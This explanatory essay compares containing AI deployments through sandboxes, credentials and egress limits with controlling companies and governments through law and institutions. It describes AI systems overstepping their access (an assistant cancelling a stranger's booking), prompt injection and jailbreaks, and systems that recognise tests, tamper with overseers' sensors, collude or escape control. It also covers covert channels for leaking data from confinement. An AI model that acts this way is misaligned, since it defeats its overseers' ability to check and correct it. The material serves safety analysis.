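# How containing many AI deployments compares with controlling organisations

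## What it means to contain an AI system and to control an organisation

In computer security and AI safety, containment means technical limits on what an AI system can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. Institutional control means restraining an organisation through law, audit, sanctions, competition, internal rules and the people inside it. Both are meant to limit the damage a capable party can do when someone gives it work and cannot watch all of it.

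Some people argue that even large numbers of AI systems are easier to keep within technical limits than companies or governments are to keep within legal ones. Others reply that many copies of one system may fail together, and that the limits can be no better than the company that sets them. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether separate AI deployments are independent of one another and whether containment can be stronger than the organisation that operates it. Both questions are unclear until the terms are defined, because people on both sides use "easier" and "independent" to mean several different things.

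### Models, instances, deployments and agents

A model is the trained program, a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn input into output. An instance is one running copy of the model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties the word to one user and one context window, which is the text a model works from at a given moment. An instance in this sense is roughly a single chat session. Two instances of the same model share the same numbers and differ only in the text they are working from. They can still behave quite differently, because users give different instructions and an attacker may have hijacked one of them.

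A deployment is a model put to use by a particular operator, with particular tools and permissions. It may include many instances of the model. If an insurer sorts claims with a model and a hospital drafts letters with the same model, those are two deployments. The operator is sometimes hard to identify, because one firm may run a model for a second firm, which modifies the system and sells it to a third.

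An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. For example, a system that logs in and submits a form is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts the form for a person to submit is not. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products, each of which had to meet four criteria: it makes consequential decisions without continuous human input, it pursues a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, it can change something in its environment, and it can handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a job, so the number of running instances can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

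### The layers of containment

The first layer is the process sandbox, a restricted computing environment around a single program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes it as a limited view of the machine, in which the program can access only the files, network connections and settings that the operator has explicitly allowed. The paper adds that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the barrier. If an agent can have an outside tool act for it, even a perfect sandbox does not really contain it.

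Most process sandboxes share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every program's requests for memory, files and network. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, notes that a kernel bug in one such container is therefore a bug in all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, so a fault in one guest kernel does not by itself spread to other virtual machines. However, virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a lighter tool on the grounds that this overhead is out of proportion when an agent wants to run a script lasting 50 milliseconds.

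Even inside a virtual machine, an agent usually needs some of the user's documents, so the operator sets file permissions that determine which folders the agent can see and whether it can read, write or delete files there.

Egress control limits which outside services a contained system may contact, commonly through a list of permitted addresses. It does not limit what the agent does once it reaches a permitted service. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes an assistant that, while booking a gym class, cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked to. The assistant had legitimate access to the booking service and stayed within its boundary, but the service did not restrict that access to bookings made by the assistant's user.

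Credentials close part of that gap. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is calling and what the caller may do. Under least privilege, a program or person gets only the access the task needs, so an agent holds a narrow credential that expires soon. *Tracekit Box* keeps the real secret outside the virtual machine. The agent holds a placeholder, and a separate program on the host replaces it with the secret for approved destinations only. Revocation matters most in an emergency, because a service can refuse a cancelled token even while the agent is still running.

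Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at the start. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists how to do this as an open question, along with how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

All these layers limit the blast radius, the most damage a system could do with the access it has. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training a model to behave well makes failure less likely, while containment caps the damage. Containment sets beforehand what the agent is able to do, whereas under supervision a person or another program watches the agent and approves or blocks each step.

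Many operators may not use these layers. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of sandboxing or virtual machines for 9 of the 30 products they studied at the end of 2025, though the true figure may be higher. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox, but acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal.

### The means of institutional control

Organisations pose the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe what they do. "Agent" here is the economist's term for anyone who acts for another, not a reference to software. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, sorts the traditional remedies by when they apply: incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards.

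Laws limit what an organisation may do. Licensing is the most preventive form of law, since a bank without a licence may not take deposits at all. In an audit, an outsider examines the organisation's accounts. Kolt lists financial audits, shareholder meetings and duties to report among the means of monitoring within a company. Sanctions fall either on the firm, as fines, damages or exclusion from public contracts, or on individuals, as dismissal, a ban from directorships or prison. The distinction matters because shareholders may pay a fine for a decision that a manager made and has already been rewarded for.

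Other means of control work from inside the organisation. In a hierarchy, superiors can give orders, review performance, and promote or dismiss people. Separation of powers divides a dangerous act among people who do not answer to each other. A state divides power among its legislature, executive and courts, and an accounts office has one clerk approve a payment and another release it. The most extreme means is dissolution, in which a court can wind up a company and sell what it owns. A government has no superior within its own borders that can dissolve the state. Voters or courts may remove the people in office, but the state continues.

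Much of this works by threat of punishment. Kolt cites the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who observed that the criminal law punishes bank robbery but does not require searching everyone who walks into a bank. Containment is closer to searching everyone. The two approaches overlap, though, since companies also lock doors and limit passwords, and people inside institutions decide how to configure every sandbox. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, calls for institutions that penalise unacceptable conduct by AI agents too. It also says that researchers had long known how to mitigate some prominent incidents of the past year, and that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them.

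### Four meanings of "easier"

One thing can be easier to control than another in at least four ways, and evidence that it is easier in one way is often weak evidence that it is easier in the others.

Preventing harm means either making a party unable to do a harmful act, for example by withholding a permission it needs, or leading it to choose not to, for example by making a credible threat.

Noticing harm means that somebody responsible finds out while the knowledge is still useful. Measures that prevent harm can also make it harder to notice. Anthropic found that a sealed virtual machine also shut out the security software that corporate customers use to monitor their computers. Kolt points out that complete monitoring is rarely possible in organisations, partly because people hire specialists for skills they lack and so cannot judge the work. A company that uses an AI agent for the same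 reason has the same difficulty.

Stopping harm means ending it once it has begun and, where possible, reversing it. This requires both enough time to intervene and a way to stop the system. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of 30 products, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

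The last meaning is the usefulness lost. One can contain a system by never switching it on, or control a firm by forbidding it to trade, but neither is then of any use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That may be sound advice, but following it means giving up most of what vendors are selling. Controls also make organisations less productive, because they have to employ compliance staff, wait for slow approvals and turn away business. Anyone who claims that AI is easier to contain therefore needs to state how much work the contained system still does.

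### Three senses of "independent"

Deployments are fully independent when they cannot communicate, have separate operators and do not tend to fail together. Each condition can hold without the others.

A company might run 200 instances in 200 sealed virtual machines. The instances cannot communicate, but they share one operator, who can quickly misconfigure all of them. Two rival companies might each deploy the same model. Their operators are separate, but any flaw in the model is present in both deployments. A company might also let two quite different models share a folder. These models can pass messages to each other but are unlikely to make the same mistake.

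Chan and colleagues define instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. Including shared things is useful because two agents that never communicate can together overdraw an account. But the definition covers only the effects of one instance on another, and so leaves out correlated failure, in which many systems fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a cause. The conditions for correlated failure are common, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

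A made-up example shows why this third sense matters. Suppose 200 instances each receive a copy of the same forged invoice, and each has a 1 per cent chance of accepting it. On average, two will accept it, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one instance accepts it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or roughly 87 per cent, and the chance that all 200 do is practically nil. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 99 per cent chance that none accepts it and a 1 per cent chance that all 200 do. A company that can absorb two bad payments but not 200 is therefore much safer if the errors are independent. Correlation also makes double-checking less effective. A second reader whose errors are independent cuts the chance of acceptance to one in 10,000, while one whose errors are perfectly correlated leaves it at one in 100.

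All of this also applies to people. Two hundred clerks trained from the same manual share its errors, and a bonus scheme can tempt them all at once.

### One job, 200 clerks or 200 instances

A company might want to hand over the processing of its incoming invoices, which involves matching each one to an order, querying the odd ones and preparing payment. It could hire a contractor with 200 staff or run 200 instances of a rented model itself.

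The company can restrict the accounts it issues to the contractor's clerks. It can let them see only their own suppliers' records, let them prepare payments but not release them, and require a second signature above a certain amount. Outside its own systems, the company has little control beyond the contract. Clerks go home, remember prices, and talk to one another and to suppliers. The company can put each AI instance in its own virtual machine, show it one batch of invoices, and block every outside connection except the one to the accounts system. But the instances' permissions grow as the work requires more access. For example, an instance needs email access to contact a supplier about a disputed invoice.

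The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments.

Invoices bring a further problem because strangers write them. A forged letter announcing new bank details can fool a clerk or an agent. An agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed where an AI system will read it and written to make the system follow someone else's instructions. A clerk who finds an order to ignore the boss printed on an invoice will probably dismiss it or show it to a colleague.

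The company can observe different kinds of evidence about a contractor and an AI instance. It sees the contractor's work through reports, samples and the audit rights it negotiated, and sometimes because a clerk objects to an instruction and tells someone. With an AI instance, it can record every file the instance opens and every action it takes, and keep the log where the instance cannot alter it. Interpreting the log is harder than keeping it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such records grow long and repetitive, that the same prompt can produce different actions on different days, and that when several agents handle one payment it may be unclear which of them caused an error. In the procurement case above, the fraudulent payments looked legitimate in the log because a trusted agent had made them.

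How easily an act can be undone depends mostly on how far its effects have spread. *Sandlock* can hold back an agent's changes to files until the operator has reviewed them and chosen to keep or discard them, so a day of bad bookkeeping by 200 instances might be undone in minutes. An accounts system with decent backups can reverse clerks' changes too, though more slowly, and restoring a backup doesn't remove what a clerk has learned. Once money has left the bank, getting it back is the same problem whether an agent or a clerk sent it. Stopping the work leaves invoices unprocessed in both cases. The company can revoke 200 agents' tokens together and close the contractor's 200 accounts just as fast, but with the contractor it then faces notice periods and perhaps a lawsuit.

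The two cases differ most in punishment. A dishonest clerk can lose a job or go to prison, and the contractor can lose its fee, pay damages or lose the next contract. Clerks and contractor know this beforehand, which is meant to deter them. An instance has no wages or career to lose. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who remark that robots don't necessarily care about money and maximise whatever their programming tells them to. He adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, which a threat would do little to prevent even if the system could respond to one. The company can delete the instance, change its instructions or switch to another model, but these are repairs rather than punishments. A supplier that loses money will seek compensation from the company, or from the model's developer so far as contract and law allow.

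The two arrangements can also merge. A contractor may win the job because it has 200 staff, then give most of the work to its own AI agents. The company would then depend on sandboxes that it did not build and perhaps cannot inspect, and it could control them only through a contract, an audit clause and the threat of taking its business elsewhere.

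## Arguments that AI systems are easier or harder to contain than organisations

Much of the argument that AI systems are easier to control dates from 2023, when the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay *AI is easy to control*. They predicted that even superhuman AI would remain far more controllable than people, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They used "control" more broadly than containment, to include training a model to have the right aims as well as limiting what it can reach. They also compared AI with individual people, so their argument needs an extra step before it applies to companies and governments.

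Most of their points about individual people extend easily to organisations. An employer can't erase a clerk's memory of a failed experiment, and a regulator can't erase a bank's. But an organisation also has powers that none of its members has, which are the subject of a separate debate about corporations.

### The case for "easier"

Supporters of the claim rely on six premises about what people can do to an AI system and cannot do to a person.

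1. Operators decide what an AI system perceives. They can try one message, erase the conversation and try another, and the system never learns of the first attempt.
2. Developers can read and adjust every weight, which is one of the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can edit a person's brain in this way.
3. Operators can restore a system to an exact earlier state, so one experiment does not affect the next.
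4. Developers can test a system in millions of invented situations before anyone relies on it.
5. One improvement reaches every copy. Spending $50 million to make a single employee perfectly reliable would be a waste, but the same sum would be cheap for a model that does the work of thousands.
6. An AI system has no legal means of resisting. It cannot refuse an experiment, sue or resign.

In 2023, supporters of the view that AI is easier to control conceded that people had thousands of years of practice at controlling one another, and that control of AI was perhaps only as good so far. They expected it to become better because experiments on AI are cheap and repeatable. Pope and Belrose thought the advantage would last, since each generation of controllable AI could help to control the next.

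Byrnes (2023), who researches AI that works more like a brain, replied in detail in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In the comments, another researcher, Sam Marks, granted that developers have better access to an AI system's insides, better control over its training and inputs, and better opportunities for research than anyone has with people. The disagreement is mostly about how much developers can achieve with these advantages.

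Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, identified a gap in the hopeful argument that each generation of AI could help control the next. If people can do no more than prevent each generation from causing a catastrophe while getting useful work out of it, that would be valuable, but it would not show that the system is honestly helping to control its successor. The argument requires systems that share their overseers' aims, and containment does not give them those aims.

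### Inputs and weights

Byrnes doubts that controlling a system's inputs does much to contain it when it can think at length. He argues that a person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed staring into space, and he expects future AI to be capable of the same. Belrose replies that operators also control the system's thinking, since they can cut it short, make the system explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier point.

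Marks worries about systems that behave well in a laboratory and are then deployed where many of their interactions are hard to monitor, including some with other AI systems. An agent that reads email or invoices takes its input from strangers, and its operator can only choose which strangers' text it may read. Control over inputs therefore makes AI easier to contain than an organisation when the job is closed and the operator supplies the material, but most of that advantage disappears in open-ended work.

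The two sides also interpret jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, differently. Pope and Belrose regard them as a method of control, because the model is doing what its user wants, though not what its developer wants. Marks replied that a developer who wanted a model never to produce racist text, whatever anyone typed, has failed if a user can get some with a little effort. Marks's interpretation is more useful for containment, because an operator gains little from a system that is easy to steer if an attacker can steer it just as easily.

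Developers with access to a model's weights may still not understand them. Byrnes writes that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, whereas a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought less than a decade of research might be enough. Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), sees a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. He also expects researchers who do come to understand a model to learn how to make it more capable before they learn how to make it safe.

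Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which was about changing a model rather than understanding it. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that improves a score. This works even if nobody knows how the model works internally. Pope and Belrose think it would also remove a secret plan to harm people, because training would repurpose the circuitry behind it to improve the model's performance. Byrnes objects that people can harbour a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts. He suspects that brains, and AI systems that learn as brains do, revise their desires by a cruder method than gradient descent.

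Even if Pope is right about the method, the result depends heavily on how the system's behaviour is scored. Marks points out that evaluators can reward only what looks good to them, so training may produce a system that learns to look good, perhaps by making subtle errors or tampering with the sensors its overseers rely on. Managers who pay bonuses on reported sales face a similar problem. Access to the weights makes an AI system much easier to change than an organisation, but it doesn't yet let anyone check that the change went as intended, and that uncertainty is one reason for containment.

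### Restoring and testing

Pope and Belrose argue that resetting a system's memory makes experiments perfectly reproducible and keeps the system from adapting to the people who study it. Byrnes accepts this for language models whose weights stay fixed during use. The argument would not hold for a system that kept changing its own weights as it worked (online learning). Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly, so its developers' earlier test results would be open to question.

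Sotala thought this was too strong. He argued that if researchers had watched him for a year, read his mind and reset his memory between experiments, they could still predict him fairly well after he had read a newspaper. Byrnes replied that a better comparison was how a person changes over years. He imagined that employers could order a clone of any adult. They would not find an expert in rural Florida zoning law, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness, so many would order a capable generalist who could learn on the job. He expects similar demand for AI systems that keep learning in an almost endless variety of jobs. Belrose proposed including this learning in the tests by letting the system learn in several environments and observing what happens.

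Belrose's suggestion would help, though testers could sample only a few of the jobs a system might end up doing. On balance, being able to restore a system to an earlier state makes AI easier to contain, but this advantage shrinks the more the system learns in use. Restoring it also erases anything useful it has learned, which gives operators a reason not to do so.

Soares also doubts the tests because he thinks a capable system would have many ways to tell a simulation from a real opportunity. Developers could theorise about how it would behave when it first had a real chance to escape their control, but they could not safely test the theory beforehand. He notes that even Newtonian mechanics, after extensive confirmation, failed at high energies. People in organisations also behave differently when an auditor visits, but the auditor cannot rerun the same week a thousand times, as developers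 can with a test of an AI system. Repeated testing therefore makes AI systems easier to contain than organisations when the risk is ordinary faults. It may help very little with a system that recognises tests, and a long record of good results could then give operators false confidence.

Supporters also pointed out in 2023 that each new OpenAI assistant followed its developer's wishes more reliably than the last. That trend is weaker evidence now. Developers and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by leading models, according to Axios reporting cited in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The number of incidents may not mean that models misbehave at a higher rate, since people use them far more than they did in 2023, but it is no longer safe to assume that newer models behave better.

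### Copies and legal rights

AI systems are easier to repair than organisations in one respect. A developer that corrects a fault in a model can replace every copy it runs, while a company that wants 200 clerks to follow a new procedure has to train them all, and some will forget. But copying also spreads faults, and it makes one copy a poor check on another. If Byrnes is right that future systems will keep learning, copies will also come to differ, and a correction that works on one may not work on the rest.

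An AI system cannot resist restrictions in court, but the company behind it often can. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) mentions a dispute in which the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. An operator therefore meets no legal resistance when it restricts its own AI, but a government restricting a company's AI may meet as much as in any other dispute with a company.

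Some legal scholars argue that AI systems' lack of legal rights makes them more dangerous. They model humans and advanced AI systems under present law as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other permanently, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The scholars propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that they would have something to gain from cooperating. This argument applies only to systems that have their own goals and could win such a conflict. For present systems, the lack of rights makes containment easier.

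### Operators who loosen the limits

Byrnes gives most weight to an objection that holds even if all six premises are true. If controlling AI had an easy technical solution, he would still expect AI to escape human control, because some people would not use the solution. Some would want a result, such as winning a war or making money, and build a system strongly driven to achieve it. Others would trust a poorly designed safeguard, think it wrong to keep AI subservient, or want to see what happens. He therefore expects supervised and uncontrolled systems to coexist, and thinks the outcome depends on regulation and on whether attack or defence is easier.

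This objection implies that containment is harder in practice, but it has no bearing on how strong a barrier can be. It also weakens the contrast with organisations, because organisations decide whether to put up the barrier and keep it there.

Operators have a reason to loosen the limits on an AI system because a tightly contained system can do less. In one forum exchange, a participant pointed out that an AI system needs to know nothing about the world to do theoretical mathematics. To cure cancer, it needs physics, chemistry and biology, and to win a war or an election, it needs to know how human society works. In a contest, the side that gives its system the most complete and recent data will probably win.

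Another participant proposed a sealed sandbox without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness, and expected almost no loss of performance. A critic replied that a system designing a faster computer chip would need detailed knowledge of existing factories and a conversation with engineers about what they wanted. An unrestricted system could also buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The two meant different things by "performance", since a sealed sandbox may slow a program's calculations very little and still rule out most of the jobs people would pay for.

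Defenders of strict containment reply that a system which only answers questions could still be extremely useful, and that even partial containment gains time, whereas a system whose goals are only partly right might be disastrous. They concede that companies have little incentive to accept the loss and that governments would probably have to require it. If so, strict containment depends on controlling companies, although containment was supposed to be the easier task.

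### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI"

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual argument for catastrophe in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they work towards particular outcomes. Second, their goals will probably be very bad for humanity, because nobody knows how to specify good goals or reliably instil them. Third, a set of such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

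Grace then restated the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals humanity would want, and a goal such as revenue could be useful for a while and harmful later. A corporation can also draw on far more intelligence than any one person. The same reasoning therefore implies that corporations are about to take control of the future. Few people believe that, so Grace concludes that at least one step in the argument must be wrong or incomplete.

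She expected people to answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough. She replied, fairly, that the argument about AI should then mention these properties and show that AI lacks the ones that make corporations safe. Her conclusion was about the argument, and she did not infer that AI is as safe as a corporation. She still thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. She also assumed that people keep corporations under control "for some definition of 'under control'", which is a claim about how well people have controlled them so far.

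In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are literally intelligent agents under a standard textbook definition, because they perceive their surroundings and act on them. He included governments, unions and churches in the same class. A large organisation is distinct from even its most powerful member, as Apple showed when it fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

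Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and worried more about corporations. They may live for ever, and competition eliminates those that do not protect themselves, so the survivors behave as though they had a drive to survive. They can influence the laws meant to bind them, move their headquarters to countries with friendlier governments, and merge, split or create dummy companies that hide who is responsible. These traits make corporations harder to contain than AI, at least for now. Kuipers notes that a robot may or may not have a survival drive. A model also runs on hardware that somebody else owns, and under present law it has no property to buy influence with. However, its operator may have plenty of money and influence.

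### How corporations differ from a superintelligence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest response to the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He compares corporations with an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and most of the differences he finds make the AI harder to contain.

Unlike AI systems, organisations depend on staff who can refuse orders. Yudkowsky writes that even tobacco companies consist of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A corporation rarely acts in a unified way against the personal interests of everyone in it. An AI system lacks this safeguard, so containing it depends more on outside limits. O'Keefe applies the same point to governments. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and their own duty to obey the law, and they may face punishment from which the president is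 protected. AI systems built to be perfectly obedient would not fear prosecution or have a crisis of conscience. An AI workforce that never disobeys might therefore be easy for a government to contain but make the government itself harder to control.

Executives can be personally liable for crimes that mainly benefit their company, and the risk of prison gives them a reason to refuse to take part. Nothing comparable restrains an AI system, so AI is harder to control by threats, though this doesn't affect how well technical barriers contain it.

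Corporations also think no faster than their staff. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. It could choose its best player but would probably not play much above that person's level. Thousands of engineers can design a better airliner than any one of them could, because the work divides into parts, but hiring more people doesn't speed up a single chain of thought. An AI system might think and act faster than people can react, which would make it harder to supervise and stop. Speed matters less for containment, where the operator sets the limits beforehand, unless the operator has to notice a fault and repair it in time.

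A corporation is also constrained by rivals of equal size, larger alliances, governments and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Yudkowsky argues that a small lead in AI could grow very large if the leading system began to improve itself. A rival project two months behind might then be unable to catch up. This would make AI harder to contain, but only if progress is that sudden. If many systems improve together, an AI system might have as many rivals as a company does.

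Two differences in how AI systems and corporations grow also make AI harder to contain. An AI system might improve its own algorithms, so limits that were adequate for one version would have to contain a stronger one. A corporation cannot redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve its own thinking often end in more bureaucracy. An AI system might also expand by adding copies that cooperate perfectly, whereas a corporation must persuade more people to cooperate.

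Finally, corporations are fairly predictable. Their strategy is often worse than what their smartest employee could devise, and outsiders can frequently see a better one. A superintelligence might use methods that no human had imagined, so the designers of its sandbox could not have planned for them. This too makes AI harder to contain, and it is probably the hardest difference to test in advance.

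Yudkowsky's list is persuasive about the system he describes, but he gave that system some of its properties by definition, such as the paperclip maximiser's desire to eliminate all opposition. Existing AI systems may have only some of these properties, and a system slightly more capable than a person might have few of them. Yudkowsky warns against using the analogy to argue that superintelligence is no more dangerous than a corporation. He also objects to calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

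Other critics of Grace say the main difference is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small share of the world's people, and those people only partly agree and have trouble coordinating. In the discussion afterwards, one commenter suggested that much depends on whether AI systems would collude by default. The commenter reasoned that better weapons have made each soldier far more powerful, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city. A coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, and many coups fail, partly because plotters cannot be sure of one another. Copies of a single model might be able to rely on each other more. If they can't, dividing work among many AI systems could be a safeguard, as the separation of powers is in a state.

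### Governments as the comparison

Another reply to Grace is that governments are a better comparison than corporations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and people who worry about AI worry most about the most powerful systems. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people and caused disasters. Corporations may look tame partly because governments restrain them, for example by not letting them own nuclear weapons.

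The critic who made this point was unsure whether the record of governments supports the case for AI risk or undermines it. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever. The comparison makes AI look easier to contain than the most powerful organisations, because a government has nobody above it who can switch it off. But it also makes Grace's argument less reassuring, because it suggests that a powerful agent without a superior can do enormous harm.

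AI may also change what an organisation is. Kuipers imagined a financial corporation with no human workers, managers or even shareholders, and thought it a plausible goal for companies that see human work only as a cost. Such a company would have a corporation's legal powers but no people who might refuse an order. *All Watched Over* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described future AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule that country. People who think AI systems are easier to contain than organisations have a similar worry. If AI is so controllable, governments and rich companies will be able to buy loyal intelligence, and power may become more concentrated than ever.

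### Liability and competition

The economist Robin Hanson accepts the comparison with organisations and finds it reassuring. In *AI Risk Again* (2023) he describes large organisations as already "super-intelligences" in effect, and says people mostly keep them under control. He measures failures of control by the rents leaders take, which are what they gain from their position at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He argues that competition keeps these rents tolerable. AI-run ventures might be harder to oversee, but Hanson thinks people would still have a rich and growing future even if rents were two or four times as high. He expects some ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks humanity as a whole would do fine as long as each was a small part of the world economy.

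He adds law to the argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He argues that companies test their AI systems in detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment the systems cause. He doesn't think AI needs to share human morality, because in his view people refrain from violence and theft mainly out of fear of punishment and disapproval. He had already argued in *Prefer Law to Values* that it matters most that future robots be productive and law-abiding.

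Hanson concedes that an AI failure might hurt outsiders more than the company responsible, and would then extend liability and perhaps require insurance. In *Foom Liability* he considers "foom", a sudden explosion in one system's power, and proposes strict liability, under which the owner pays for damage even if nobody can prove carelessness, as with dynamite or pet tigers. He would add punitive damages where harm might otherwise go unpunished, with larger penalties the closer an incident came to catastrophe.

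The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) that near misses should be penalised because no company can pay for a catastrophe. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, no plausible insurance policy would cover them, and most of the harm would go uncompensated. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm victims actually suffered.

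A company's own expected loss can be far smaller than the harm it risks causing. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Now suppose the company also has a 1 in 4 chance each year of a near miss, for which a court would make it pay $4 billion. Its expected penalty is $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. If near misses were ten times rarer, the penalty would have to be $40 billion, which the company could not pay. Penalising near misses therefore works only if they are frequent and somebody notices them and proves them in court.

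AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* objects that liability and competition work only while AI systems stay within the existing legal order. Customers cannot switch to a rival product if the first one has disabled the courts. Hanson answers that progress will probably be gradual and widely shared, so no single system will get far enough ahead to do this. A later exchange, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, considers why owners might fail to notice an AI system's early growth. One side points out that superintelligence cannot be the reason, because the system is not yet superintelligent at that stage. The other replies that developers often do not know what their models can do during training, or for a while afterwards.

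Competition may also fail if the competitors are too alike. A reply in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* suggests there may never be rival AI factions, because the systems could be copies of one base model or products of similar training. Hanson also assumes that companies and customers roughly choose the values their AI systems act on. A commenter in *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023* calls this assumption the crux and says current technology doesn't let them choose those values. Another commenter points to GPT-4, which behaved much better than the reported raw model OpenAI trained it from. That is evidence that training changes behaviour, but it doesn't show why the model behaves as it does.

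Hanson treats containing AI and controlling organisations as similar problems with similar remedies, so his view gives no reason to think AI is easier to contain than organisations. These remedies act on the AI system's owner. A fine gives a company a reason to build a better sandbox, but it has no effect on a system that the company can no longer restrain.

### The facts in dispute

Several factual claims would change the answer if evidence settled them:

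- Operators keep the limits in place when a competitor gains by dropping them. If they do not, the strength of the technology matters much less than the behaviour of the companies that use it.
- A contained system can still do most of the work that people want from it. If it cannot, operators will be under constant pressure to give it more access.
- AI systems behave in use as they did in tests. If they can recognise a test, or change a good deal on the job, then repeated testing is a much smaller advantage than its supporters believe.
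- Separate deployments fail separately and do not collude. Hanson needs this for competition to work, and so does anyone who wants to use one AI system to check another.
- AI progress is gradual enough for people to notice dangerous behaviour and respond. Near-miss penalties depend on this, and so does any barrier that needs repair after a fault comes to light.
- People really do keep companies and governments under control. Grace's argument and Hanson's both rest on it, and the worse that record is, the less it reassures anyone about AI, even if AI proves the easier of the two to contain.

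## Formal results on barriers and on incentives

Computer scientists began studying barriers, and economists incentives, long before there were AI agents to contain. Their results show what a barrier or a penalty needs in order to work, but can't settle factual disputes about how AI systems or companies behave.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might do its job badly, but the wrong results would then help the customer claim compensation. It might also pass the data to its owner, which the customer would probably never discover. Confining the program means ensuring that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the customer, even if it stops working as a result. This standard is strict because it covers every possible program, including one written to leak.

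Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can leave data for its owner, such as a file or a shared setting. Legitimate channels are messages the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, whose amounts could encode a little information. Covert channels are side effects not meant to carry information. For example, a program that alternates between heavy and light use of a shared computer slows other programs in a pattern, which one of them could read as a message. The signal may be faint and slow, but the methods engineers use on noisy telephone lines can make it reliable unless the effect is exactly zero.

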